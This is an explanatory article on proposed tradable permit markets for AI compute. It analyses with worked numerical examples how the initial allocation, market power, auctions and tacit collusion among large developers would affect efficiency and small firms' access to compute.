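# Strategic behaviour in markets for tradable compute permits: market power, hoarding and gaming

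## What is a tradable compute permit, and who has proposed a market in them?

A tradable compute permit is a right to use a set amount of computing power for artificial intelligence, within a total that a regulator has fixed in advance. A company that needs more than its permits cover must buy from one that has permits to spare. The idea is modelled on pollution markets, such as the one in which companies in the European Union have traded carbon permits since 2005. No such market for computing power appears to exist yet, and the proposals with any detail all date from 2026.

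Supporters hope that a permit market would move scarce computing power to those who can do most with it, and make it easier for smaller developers to work in a field where a few companies own most of the machines. Both outcomes depend on how those few companies would behave. A firm that needs a large share of the permits can change their price by buying more or fewer, and may have good reason to do so.

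### Compute and how to count it

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal analysis, treats "compute" as an umbrella term that commonly means hardware, including chips and the equipment around them. Permit proposals mostly use the word to mean the calculations the hardware performs, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

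In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, the most developed of the compute proposals, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that training a leading language model takes close to 10²⁷ FLOP. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer users, takes only about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a typical exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters. But by their figures OpenAI alone handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A year of answers therefore uses about as much compute as one leading training run, so a scheme that caps only training or only inference leaves a large amount of compute uncapped.

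The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists four advantages of large-scale compute as a target for governance: it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse it to someone) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

### How cap-and-trade works

The regulator sets a cap for a period, usually a year, and issues permits that add up to it. Firms then trade the permits among themselves. At the end of the period, each firm surrenders enough permits to cover what it used, and a firm that has too few pays a heavy penalty. Many schemes allow banking, which means keeping unused permits for a later year.

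Permits reach firms in one of two ways. The regulator can auction them, or it can hand them out free by some rule. Bornstein and Bedi describe two common rules from pollution markets. Under grandfathering, a firm receives a fraction of what it emitted in some past period. Under benchmarking, it receives

permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

For a steelmaker, output would be measured in tonnes of steel, and the benchmark would be a standard amount of carbon dioxide per tonne. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise or lower it for particular firms. A steelmaker that emits less per tonne than the benchmark has permits left over to sell, and one that emits more has to buy them. Regulators give permits away mainly because they fear that firms would otherwise move to places without the scheme.

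A permit is worth money only if the cap is tight enough to leave some firms short of permits. Regulators of the EU's carbon market issued too many early on, and the price crashed, writes Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, in an article for the World Economic Forum (*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*). They later tightened the cap. Christoph writes that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47% to date, but he does not say how much of that fall the scheme caused.

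An invented example shows how trading permits is supposed to benefit both buyer and seller. A regulator caps compute at 100 units and gives a large firm and a small firm 50 one-unit permits each. The marginal value of compute, which is the value of one more unit, is $100 for the large firm and $60 for the small one, minus $1 for every unit the firm already uses. With 50 permits each, the marginal value is $50 for the large firm and $10 for the small one, so both gain if the small firm sells some permits to the large one at a price in between. If both treat the market price as given, they trade until their marginal values are equal at $30. The large firm then holds 70 permits and the small firm 30, and each is $200 better off than before.

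This market is efficient because permits have gone to the users who value them most, marginal values are equal, and no further trade could benefit both sides. Value here means what a firm would pay, not whether its model benefits the world.

The second test is access, meaning whether small firms, universities and newcomers can obtain compute on workable terms. The example is less clear on this test. The small firm has gained $200, but it now runs 30 units of compute instead of the 50 its free permits would have covered. A university that sold its permits would likewise have more money and run fewer experiments. It could still buy permits at $30 whenever a project was worth that much, so the trade has not shut it out. But a market can pass the efficiency test and still leave small users with less compute, even when nobody has acted improperly.

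### Permits, rented machines and futures

A firm needs compute permits to use its chips for the regulated purpose, but the permits do not include the chips themselves.

Many developers own no AI chips and rent time on a cloud provider's machines. Under a permit scheme, someone would also have to surrender permits for that time. In both Bornstein and Bedi and Christoph, this duty seems to fall on the company that develops or deploys the model, so a renter would pay for both the machine time and the permits. Placing the duty on the cloud provider would be easier to enforce, but it would give control of small developers' permits to companies that in several cases compete with them.

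A compute future is a financial contract that fixes a price today for computing time at a later date. The parties can settle it in cash against an index of rental prices. A developer that fears rental prices will rise can buy futures as insurance. The contract gives its holder no right that a regulator must honour, and there is no limit on the number of contracts.

This difference in supply matters for strategy. If someone buys up rented compute and drives up its price, chipmakers have a reason to build more, which eventually eases the shortage. Under a cap, firms can't create more permits, so if one firm withholds some, the others must do without them until the regulator issues more.

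### What the proposals would cap

Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference. Their paper came out in January 2026, and a version of it, *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, appeared as a position paper at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They reject a blanket cap on the compute used for development as harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They argue that companies earn their revenue from inference and that it accounts for a disproportionate share of AI's emissions.

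Their permits directly limit electrical power, and their example uses ten allowances of one megawatt each. How many FLOP a company can run on its permits depends on its hardware and software. A company with permits *A* that needs power *E* per FLOP can run *A*/*E* FLOP, so halving *E* doubles the computing it can do on the same permits.

Christoph, writing in February 2026, would instead cap the total compute used for high-stakes training runs in a given period. A regulator would define which runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. The number of permits a run needs would also depend on its risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier accordingly. With a multiplier of 0.8, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP; with 1.5, it would need permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶. (These figures are illustrations,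 as the article gives none.) The cap therefore does not fix the physical amount of compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would cover 1.25 × 10²⁷. A developer could also relieve a shortage of permits by persuading the evaluators to lower its multiplier.

The third proposal is part of Plan A, a much broader scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction. Countries cap the production of robots and compute, and companies need permits to build either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the scenario as saying that permits are "sold to the highest bidder", after which holders can trade them freely. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong,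 reports that production may grow fourfold a year, and that the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that sells for $30,000 or more). A permit for one robot then costs around $200,000, which the reviewer thinks is too low given the scenario's own assumptions.

The other two schemes ration use period by period, so a firm must keep obtaining permits to go on computing. Under Plan A, a company that obtains a building permit gets a chip it can run for years. The permit's price should therefore reflect the chip's value over its whole life, and a company that buys heavily early on keeps the advantage.

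Plan A also holds a second, smaller cap-and-trade scheme in reserve, for ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, by the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's consumer devices, which nobody could do in secret today. That safety margin would shrink if production headed for about twice its current level. Governments might then cap and trade consumer chips, have them redesigned so that they cannot train AI, or do both by capping only the chips that had not been redesigned. At current growth rates, this would not arise until the mid-2030s.

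### Who would receive the permits, and for what purpose

Bornstein and Bedi would give free permits to every company that uses more than a prescribed number of FLOP, because they fear that developers would relocate rather than pay, which they call AI leakage. They reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would then have to turn some of them away. Instead, they adapt the benchmark formula, using a company's FLOP as its output and a standard amount of power per FLOP as the benchmark, so companies that do more computation receive more permits.

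Suppose two companies each run 100 units of FLOP, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of FLOP, and each company receives 100 permits. The first needs 0.8 units of power per unit of FLOP, so it uses 80 permits and has 20 to sell. The second needs 1.2, so it uses 120 permits and has to buy those 20. The two authors expect income from such sales to help small companies, provided the small company is also the more energy-efficient one and is big enough to fall under the scheme.

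"Efficiency" in their paper means less power per FLOP. A scheme could achieve that without getting permits to the users who value them most, or the reverse. Their stated goals are accessibility and sustainability. As evidence that scarcity leads developers to economize on compute, they cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that built competitive models at a fraction of the usual cost while American export rules restricted its access to chips. This is suggestive, but DeepSeek is one company that faced an outright shortage, and a modest permit price might have much weaker effects.

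In Christoph's scheme the regulator would auction at least some permits, though he does not specify the auction format or say whether anyone would get permits free. The scheme is mainly meant to improve safety. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits, so safety work would save them money. He also claims that trade would be economically efficient because it would allocate "scarce frontier compute to the highest-value uses". His discussion of access is mostly about countries. Auction revenue would pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other public goods in places that now depend on a few jurisdictions for chips and cloud services.

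Plan A's permits go to whoever pays most, and governments pass the revenue to their citizens as a dividend. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained that nations in the scenario use the scheme to hold economic growth to about one doubling a year because they fear the effects of anything faster. He added that this is not one of the plan's core principles. The plan does aim to spread AI across many companies and countries, but mainly through a slower race and published research. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likens the permit scheme to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and observes that it spreads the proceeds but leaves ownership with a narrow group. That is a serious gap by the access test, because a dividend does not give small laboratories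 access to chips.

Countries would also have to divide the cap among themselves before any company could bid. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The reviewer argues that a per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to shares based on what each country already has. The second dispute is about grandfathering, as it is with firms, but between countries.

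None of these proposals includes an analysis of strategic behaviour. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies compute less under their scheme, but in their model every company buys and sells at a set price that its own trades cannot affect. On market power, they remark only that a regulator could lower the assistance factor of a firm guilty of monopolistic actions. Christoph worries that developers will split up their training runs to stay below the threshold, but that is evasion, a different problem from a large firm exercising market power in permits.

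### Limits without trade

Some proposals restrict compute without creating a market in it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas for American regulation, would require each frontier company to use a minimum share of its compute for approved purposes. The suggested minimums are 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes or for donations of compute to safety nonprofits, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split.

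The rule sets no total for the industry, and a company cannot sell the part of its 5% that it does not need. A company with a million chips keeps 50,000 for capability research and one with 100,000 keeps 5,000, however useful more would be to either. This is inefficient because the rule has no way to move compute to the more valuable project. But there are no permits for a large company to buy up, and the donations could bring some compute to organisations that have little.

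Another design would put a hard cap on the compute that AI companies devote to internal research and tax research compute below the cap at a rate that rises with use. A tax puts a price on compute, as a permit does, but the government sets that price, so a company cannot raise the tax its rivals pay by buying more compute.

### Where governments stand

No government appears to have adopted or formally proposed a tradable compute permit. *LLM Harms* (2025) says that people had floated cap-and-trade for FLOP in policy discussions and that it would need pilot projects. However, its example is a licence for training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, which limits neither the number of runs nor their total size and gives the holder nothing to sell.

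So far, governments have used compute as a trigger for regulation. The EU's AI Act sets thresholds of training compute above which a model faces closer scrutiny, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found training compute to be by far the most common metric for thresholds in existing AI policy. The report recommended using it at most as a first filter, partly because better algorithms keep changing what a given number of FLOP can do. A permit market would face the same problem. Thresholds give regulators practice in measuring compute, but a company that crosses one takes nothing away from its competitors. They therefore provide little evidence of how firms would behave in a market where each permit one company holds is unavailable to the others. That evidence has to come from pollution markets.

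## Does it matter who receives the permits first?

The initial allocation of permits affects which firms get richer. It also affects which firms do the computing if one firm is large enough to move the permit price, but not if no firm can influence the price. Economists derived these results for pollution permits between 1972 and 1984. The same algebra applies to compute, but nobody can test the results there until a compute permit market exists.

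### When no firm can move the price

A price taker is a firm too small to affect the permit price, which it therefore treats as given. Suppose such a firm receives *e* free permits and ends up using *x* units of compute, which are worth V(*x*) to it. If it uses more than *e*, it buys the difference at the market price *p*. If it uses less, it sells the difference. Either way, its net gain is

V(*x*) − *p*(*x* − *e*).

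One more unit of compute has a marginal value of V′(*x*) to the firm and costs it *p*, because the firm must either buy another permit or give up the chance to sell one. The firm therefore adds compute until V′(*x*) = *p*. This condition does not depend on how many free permits the firm received. Free permits are like a cash gift of *p* × *e*, which does not make an extra experiment any more worthwhile.

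Every price taker faces the same price, so marginal values end up equal across firms. In the earlier example, the firms started with 50 permits each, and trading left the large firm with 70 and the small one with 30. If the regulator had given all 100 permits to the small firm, trading would still have led to 70 and 30, but the small firm would have been $1,500 richer than under the even split and the large firm $1,500 poorer.

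Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved the general result for pollution. He started from the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that society could, in theory, deal with pollution by creating a separate market for each kind of harm between each polluter and each victim, but that every such market would have only one buyer and one seller. Nothing would force those two to trade at a competitive price. Montgomery's licences bring many polluters into the same market.

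Montgomery's result had a complication involving location, which Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) explained and partly removed in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*. When licences limit the concentration of a pollutant at particular places, competitive trade reaches the cheapest pattern of emissions from any first allocation. Montgomery found that when licences instead limit each firm's emissions, trade from some first allocations would not reach that pattern. Krupnick and colleagues traced this to his rule that no trade could raise pollution at any place. Once they relaxed the rule and required trades only to meet the air-quality standard, the first allocation again made no difference.

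Compute permits avoid the problem of location, since a calculation counts the same against the cap wherever a firm runs it. But the number of FLOP a permit covers varies by firm. In Christoph's scheme, a developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 keeps computing until one more unit is worth 0.8 times the permit price, while a developer with a multiplier of 1.5 stops when one more unit is still worth 1.5 times the price. Trade equalises the marginal value of a permit but leaves the marginal value of compute higher at the developer with worse safeguards, which is presumably what the regulator wants.

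Tietenberg (2003), in *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons*, points out that Montgomery's result is politically useful because a regulator can hand out permits to win support, or to be fair, without raising the total cost of meeting the cap. Alaska's fisheries gave some of their catch quota to communities instead of individuals to protect community interests. A compute regulator could likewise give permits to universities. By the same result, however, the universities would end up with more money but no more compute than if they had received no permits. The result assumes that firms can pay for any compute worth its price, so it does not apply to a laboratory that has worthwhile projects but cannot raise the cash for them. Free permits could let such a laboratory run those projects.

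Power producers in the EU's carbon market received free permits until 2012. From 2013 they had to pay for them, except in ten countries that obtained an exemption. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, compared producers that lost their free permits with producers that kept them. Overall, losing the free permits did not appear to change emissions, and the firms bought more permits to make up for the loss. Small emitters showed some signs of a change, which Zaklan attributed to trading costs or behavioural bias.

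Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, re-ran the analysis with other ways of matching firms and other cutoffs between small and large emitters. They generally confirmed the overall finding and the one for large emitters, but mostly could not confirm the one for small emitters. Changing the definition of which firms had lost their free permits reversed the sign of most estimates, which makes the whole finding less secure.

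The larger emitters in Zaklan's study were also large only relative to other power producers. They shared a market with refineries, steelworks and cement plants across the EU, so even a big polluter could have little effect on the price. The study therefore supports Montgomery's result for price takers. A leading AI developer might need a much larger share of a compute cap than these power producers needed of the EU emissions cap.

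### The formal model for compute

Every company in Bornstein and Bedi's model is a price taker. They assume that a company using *x* FLOP gets a model with an error of 1/*x*^*k*, where *k* is a positive number, so more compute always means less error. Each FLOP costs the company *a* in electricity, cooling and so on. Without a permit scheme, the company chooses *x* to maximise

−*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*.

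The benefit of one more FLOP is *k*/*x*^(*k*+1). Setting this equal to *a* gives their first theorem:

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

Now the regulator gives the company permits for *F* FLOP, which it can trade at a price of *b* per FLOP. Each FLOP it runs now costs *a* + *b*, since it must either buy a permit or forgo selling one. Their second theorem follows:

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

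With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, use falls by 29%, from 10 to 7.07 in arbitrary units. The free permits *F* do not affect use, as expected from Montgomery's result. They affect only how many permits the company sells or buys (*F* − *x*).

The mathematics is right, but it shows little more than that a company buys less of something when its price goes up. The size of the fall depends on the permit price, *b*, which Bornstein and Bedi choose themselves. They set *b* at 0.01 in one chart and at the square root of *a* in another. When *a* is 0.01, use falls to 7.07 with the first value of *b* and to 3.02 with the second, which is 0.1.

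In a real market, the price would have to adjust until some companies wanted to buy as many permits as others wanted to sell. The model has no such condition, and adding one changes the result. Suppose all companies are identical, with *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, and each receives permits for 10 FLOP, an allowance that Bornstein and Bedi use in one of their charts. At a permit price of 0.01, every company wants to use 7.07 and sell the other 2.93. Nobody wants to buy, so the price drops to zero and every company goes back to using 10. To keep the price at 0.01, the regulator would have to issue permits for only 7.07 FLOP per company, so the cut in computing comes from the cap, which the theorems leave out.

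The same gap affects their claim that a company can end up better off under the scheme than without it. With the numbers above, a company does come out ahead if its free permits cover more than about 8.28 FLOP, because it earns enough from selling the surplus. But another company has to pay for that surplus. Payments between companies cancel out, and each company is computing less than it would freely choose. By the model's own measure of profit, then, companies as a group must lose, and some can gain only at the expense of others. (The measure leaves out any benefit to the public from lower emissions.)

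The model also treats *F* as fixed, although Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark formula gives more permits to a company that runs more FLOP. In the model, no company can move the price, so none has to respond to what another does. That assumption is reasonable for a start-up, but much less so for a company as large as OpenAI.

### When one firm can move the price

*Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) identifies Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) as the first formal study of market power in permit trading. Market power is the ability to move the permit price by buying or selling more or less. Hahn's doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981), had already modelled a market with one dominant firm, which knows that its trades affect the price, and a fringe of many price takers.

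Hahn wrote the model in terms of the cost of reducing pollution, but it is easy to restate for compute. The dominant firm receives *e* free permits and ends up with *x*. The fringe has to make do with whatever remains under the cap. Each firm in the fringe uses compute until its marginal value equals the price, so the more permits the dominant firm takes, the scarcer they are for everyone else and the higher the price goes. Call this price P(*x*). The dominant firm chooses *x* to maximise

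V(*x*) − P(*x*)(*x* − *e*),

which leads to the condition

V′(*x*) = P(*x*) + P′(*x*)(*x* − *e*).

A price taker's condition would end after P(*x*). The extra term is the effect of the firm's own trading on the price, multiplied by the number of permits it trades.

For a buyer, *x* is greater than *e* and the extra term is positive. When the firm buys one more permit, it pays for that permit and also pays slightly more for all the others it is buying. So it stops buying while compute is still worth more to it than to the fringe. For a seller, the term is negative. Keeping one more permit loses the firm a sale but raises the price of the permits it still sells. So the firm withholds some permits and uses them itself, even though they are worth more to the fringe.

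The extra term disappears only when *x* = *e*, meaning the firm does not need to trade. It then uses compute up to the point where its marginal value equals the price, as a price taker would. The market is therefore efficient only if the regulator gives the dominant firm the number of permits it would use under competition. Hahn proved that the total cost of meeting the cap rises as the allocation moves away from that number in either direction. He also showed that, under standard conditions on the demand curves, moving free permits from the fringe to the dominant firm raises the price and leads that firm to use more.

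A firm's size is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the price. A company that uses two-thirds of all permits has no reason to distort the market if it received exactly that many, while one that uses a third and has to buy them all has a strong reason to. Regulators should therefore watch how much the dominant firm trades as well as how much it holds. Hahn showed that if the fringe's demand for permits is linear, the loss in efficiency grows with the amount the dominant firm buys or sells.

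### A worked example

In this invented example, a regulator caps compute at 90 units. The large firm's marginal value is $120 minus $1 for each unit it uses. The marginal value for the fringe of small firms is $120 minus $2 for each unit they use in total.

If everyone takes the price as given, the large firm uses 60 units and the fringe uses 30, which makes their marginal values equal at a price of $60. The units each side uses are worth $5,400 to the large firm and $2,700 to the fringe. The total is $8,100, and no other division of the 90 units is worth more.

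Now let the large firm take its effect on the price into account. When it holds *x* permits the fringe has 90 − *x*, so the price is 120 − 2(90 − *x*), or 2*x* − 60. Each extra permit the large firm holds raises the price by $2. Its condition becomes

120 − *x* = (2*x* − 60) + 2(*x* − *e*),

and solving it gives

*x* = 36 + 0.4*e*.

Under competition, the answer would have been 60 for any *e*. The table below shows the results for four initial allocations, with the fringe receiving the remaining permits in each case.

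| Free permits to large firm | Large firm's trade | Large firm ends with | Fringe ends with | Price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 36 | 36 | 54 | $12 | $864 |
| 30 | buys 18 | 48 | 42 | $36 | $216 |
| 60 | none | 60 | 30 | $60 | $0 |
| 90 | sells 18 | 72 | 18 | $84 | $216 |

When the large firm starts with no permits, it buys 36, whereas it would buy 60 as a price taker. At that point one more unit of compute is worth $84 to the firm and only $12 to the fringe, so more trade could benefit both. The firm stops there because buying more would raise the price of all its purchases. When it starts with all 90 permits, it sells 18 instead of 30, and the last unit is worth $48 to it and $84 to the fringe. In every row, it trades 60% of what a price taker would.

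Trade still brings most of the possible gains when the buyer is dominant. If the firm had received no permits and could not trade, it would have run no compute and the fringe would have left 30 permits unused, for a total value of $3,600. Trade with a dominant buyer raises this to $7,236, about four-fifths of the improvement that a competitive market would bring.

How bad things get depends on how quickly marginal value falls as a firm uses more compute. If it falls by *s* dollars per unit for the large firm and *f* dollars per unit for the fringe, and competition would give the large firm *x*\* permits, the large firm ends up with

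*x* = *x*\* + (*f*/(*s* + 2*f*)) × (*e* − *x*\*).

The fraction is 0.4 in the example and is always between zero and one-half. When *f* is close to zero, the fringe will buy or sell large amounts at almost the same price, so the dominant firm can hardly move the price. These slopes are unknown for compute. A large buyer has little power over the price if small developers have many projects of roughly equal worth, but a lot if they have a few excellent projects and the rest are worth little.

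Hahn estimated the effect for pollution by simulating a permit market for sulfur oxides in Los Angeles. The largest permit holder was an electric utility that would have held between 23% and 48% of the permits under competition. Hahn assumed that the utility would be the only buyer, which gave it as much market power as possible. In one case, with natural gas supplies at their historical level and the second-strictest air-quality target, the utility's buying power halved the permit price from $2,000 to $1,000, but its share of the permits fell only from 43% to 40%. Across all cases, the efficiency loss ranged from zero to 10%. The cost of cutting another ton of pollution was fairly constant over the relevant range, so it mattered little which firm made the cuts. Hahn warned that small changes in his cost estimates had a big effect on the result.

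He measured the loss by the cost of cutting pollution. The nearest equivalent in the worked example is the value lost to the cap. Without a cap, the large firm would use 120 units and the fringe 60, worth a total of $10,800, so the cap costs $2,700 even in a competitive market. A dominant buyer that starts with no permits adds 32% to this cost, and a dominant seller that starts with all of them adds 8%. The buyer's figure is much higher than any of the Los Angeles figures, mainly because marginal values in the example fall steeply. Neither set of numbers is a forecast until someone estimates marginal values for AI developers.

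### Small firms can have more compute and be poorer

The top row of the table is the least efficient of the four and the one in which small firms do the most computing. They end up with 54 units under the dominant buyer, compared with 30 in a competitive market.

The small firms keep more of their permits but earn less from selling them. Under competition, they would sell 60 of their 90 free permits at $60 each, for $3,600. When the large firm uses its market power, it buys only 36, at $12 each, and their sales income falls to $432. Including the value of the compute they use, their total falls from $6,300 to $3,996, while the large firm gains $1,440.

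Whether access has improved for a small firm depends on whether it buys or sells permits. A newcomer with no free permits can now buy them for $12 instead of $60, so it can go ahead with a project worth $20 per unit of compute. A university that wants to use more compute than its free permits cover benefits in the same way. But a start-up that was counting on selling permits to pay its engineers has lost most of that income.

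Bornstein and Bedi's hopes for small companies depend on that income, which they expect start-ups to spend on computing equipment or use to survive their early losses. If the buyers are a few very large companies, they may be able to keep the price low. In the worked example, the buyers' market power cuts the fringe's sales income by 88%. Companies would also have less incentive to become more energy-efficient, since each permit they saved would sell for less.

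A dominant seller makes both efficiency and access worse. If the large firm starts with all 90 permits, the fringe ends up with 18 units instead of the competitive 30, and pays $84 for each instead of $60. A regulator who looked only at efficiency would still rather give the large firm all the permits than none, because the loss is $216 instead of $864. But that choice is much worse for access, because small firms would end up with a third of the compute they would have if the large firm started with none, and the price would be seven times as high.

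Auctions raise the same conflict. Nobody starts with any permits, so the large firm is a buyer, as in the top row. Hahn noted that this case fits DeLucia's earlier simulation of a water-rights auction, where the firm with market power held back its bids to keep the price low. Suppose the regulator in the example sells all 90 permits at a single price and the fringe bids honestly. The large firm again takes 36, the price is again $12, and the fringe gets 54. This time the small firms are $2,016 better off than under competition, because they buy at a low price and have nothing to sell. The public loses because auction revenue falls from $5,400 to $1,080.

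Under Plan A, that would mean a much smaller dividend for citizens, and Christoph's scheme would have less money for auditors and evaluation facilities. But holding back bids is harder than the example suggests. Hahn pointed out that the firm would need to know how much everyone else was willing to pay, and that the result assumes no resale after the auction. Plan A allows resale, so when permits sell for $12 and one more is worth $84 to the large firm, other bidders have good reason to buy extra permits to offer to the firm later. Their bids would push up the auction price.

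### Could a regulator choose the right allocation?

One remedy, based on Hahn's model, is to give the dominant firm exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market and let the small firms trade among themselves. The dominant firm would then gain nothing by moving the price.

Montero objects that a regulator rarely knows enough to do this, and that politics would prevent the constant adjustments it requires. Krupnick and colleagues, writing about a different permit design, had remarked that a regulator who knew every firm's costs could hand out the ideal allocation directly and would hardly need a market. Hahn's remedy is less demanding, because the regulator has to get only one firm's allocation right. But the right allocation depends on the fringe's demand as well as the firm's own needs, which the firm knows better than the regulator does.

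A regulator might base the allocation on past use. In the worked example, the large firm used 120 units before the cap and the fringe used 60, so allocating the 90 permits in proportion gives the large firm 60, which is the efficient number. This match is a coincidence of the chosen figures, because both marginal values start at $120 and fall to zero in a straight line.

The match would not last in a growing industry. Suppose new developers enter and the fringe doubles in size, so that its marginal value now falls by only $1 per unit. The efficient division becomes 45 permits each, at a price of $75. If the large firm still receives 60, it becomes a seller. It should sell 15 permits but sells only 10, which raises the price to $80. The newcomers pay more because the allocation was set before they entered.

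However, this mistake reduces the value by only $25, out of a possible $8,775. In the original example, the loss is 0.24 × (*e* − 60)², so an allocation that is off by 10 permits costs $24 and one that is off by 60 costs $864. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, a regulator can prevent most of the potential loss by avoiding extreme allocations, even without finding the perfect one.

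That is encouraging for free allocation by a sensible rule, but less so for a scheme that gives the biggest users nothing for reasons of fairness. Such a scheme creates a dominant buyer, as in the top row of the table. The regulator may still prefer it because small firms get more compute, but it should expect their permits to sell for much less than they would in a competitive market.

Hahn's model assumes that every firm surrenders the permits it owes. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) added the cost of enforcing compliance and found that Hahn's advice on allocation then fails except in a very special case. This cost could be substantial for compute, since a regulator would have to check how many FLOP each company had run and for what purpose.

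Hahn's model also has only one firm large enough to influence the permit price, whereas several AI developers are that large. Hahn's firm moves the price only to spend less on permits or to earn more from selling them, and it would gain nothing from a rival running short of compute.

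## What changes when several large firms hold permits?

Competition among large permit holders reduces each one's power over the price but does not eliminate it. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out what two owners of mineral springs would do if each chose how much water to sell while taking the other's sales as given. Economists apply the same reasoning to rival sellers of permits.

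### Several sellers

In this invented example, large firms hold 60 compute permits that they cannot use, split equally among them. Small firms will buy *q* permits in total at a price of *p* = 120 − 2*q*. When a holder sells one more permit, it gains the price but loses $2 on each permit it was already selling. A holder selling *x* permits therefore stops when *p* = 2*x*. With *n* equal holders, each sells 60/(*n* + 1).

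| Number of holders | Permits sold | Permits left idle | Price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | $60 | $900 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | $40 | $400 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | $20 | $100 |
| Perfect competition | 60 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Two permit holders together sell more than a single holder would, because each ignores its rival's losses when deciding how much to sell. An extra sale by either firm lowers the price both receive.

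The competitive price is zero because small firms want exactly 60 permits when permits cost nothing. In the other rows, the entire price comes from withholding. With five holders, the market does well on efficiency, wasting only $100 of a possible $3,600, but less well on access, because small firms pay $1,000 for permits that would be free under competition.

An unequal split raises the price and leaves more permits idle than an equal one. If one of two holders has 50 permits and the other has 10, the smaller one sells everything and the larger one sells 25. The price is then $50 instead of $40, and 25 permits sit idle instead of 20. Real AI developers would have some use for the permits they withheld, so fewer would sit idle, but some would go to projects worth less than the small firms' projects.

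### Holding back together

If the two equal holders each sold only 15 permits, the price would return to $60 and each would earn $900 a year instead of $800. They might manage this without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Each holds back because it expects that if it sold more, the other would too.

A firm can gain for a year by cheating. If one firm sells 15 permits, the other earns the most that year by selling 22.5, which brings in $1,012.50. Suppose the market reopens every year and the cheated firm responds by selling 20 from then on. The cheat gains $112.50 in the first year and loses $100 in every later year, so cheating pays only if it values a dollar next year at less than about 53 cents today. With five holders the figure is only slightly higher, at 57 cents, because each has just 12 permits, which limits how much a cheat can sell. Five firms have a harder problem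 in settling on the same restraint without talking and in working out who broke it.

Public data on holdings would help colluding firms detect cheating. If a register shows how many permits each company has, its rivals can see who has oversold. Without the register, they would have to guess from the price, which might have fallen only because demand was weak. In the example with two holders, if cheating took three years to detect, restraint would hold only between firms that valued next year's dollar at 81 cents or more. But the register would also let small buyers and outside researchers see large blocks of unused permits, which secrecy would hide. A regulator could keep the full record itself and publish totals, or publish company figures after a delay.

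A permit market for compute would have few large firms, identical permits and trading in every period, all of which favour tacit collusion. The pace of the industry makes collusion harder to sustain, because a developer that expects the next two years to decide who leads in AI will care little about permit income five years from now.

According to Montero, in pollution markets that let firms save permits, a sellers' cartel could keep the price at the monopoly level only if it still had market power after the saved permits ran out. It would have none if later allocations matched each firm's needs. He also notes that when a regulator auctions permits at a single price, large bidders can each understate their demand and push the price far below the competitive level without forming a cartel, even if there are many of them.

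Firms may also use permits to collude in the market for their products. *Collusive Allocation of Tradeable Pollution Permits* shows that polluting firms that sell competing products may have an incentive to coordinate their output indirectly through permit trades, and that identical firms may end up with unequal holdings as a result. An AI developer that sold permits to a rival would similarly limit how many users it could serve, and the sale would look like any other to a regulator.

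### Large buyers against large sellers

Large sellers raise the permit price by withholding permits, and large buyers lower it by buying fewer. *Market Power in a System of Tradeable CO2 Quotas* (Westskog, 1996) models both effects together in a market where countries trade carbon quotas. Each country with market power chooses how many quotas to buy or sell, given the other powerful countries' choices, and the remaining countries are price takers.

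When several large firms hold permits, each follows the rule that Hahn derived for a single dominant firm. The regulator can therefore eliminate market power only by allocating each of them exactly as many permits as it would use under competition.

Montero's numerical example for pollution permits also applies to compute permits. Two large firms and a fringe of small ones each have the same demand for permits. One large firm starts with two-thirds of the permits, the other with none, and the fringe with the remaining third, which is what it needs. Under competition, the first large firm would sell half its permits to the second. With market power on both sides, it sells only a quarter. The price stays the same because the seller raises it by exactly as much as the buyer lowers it. A regulator that checked only the price would therefore miss that one large firm was using permits for low-value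 projects when the other needed them.

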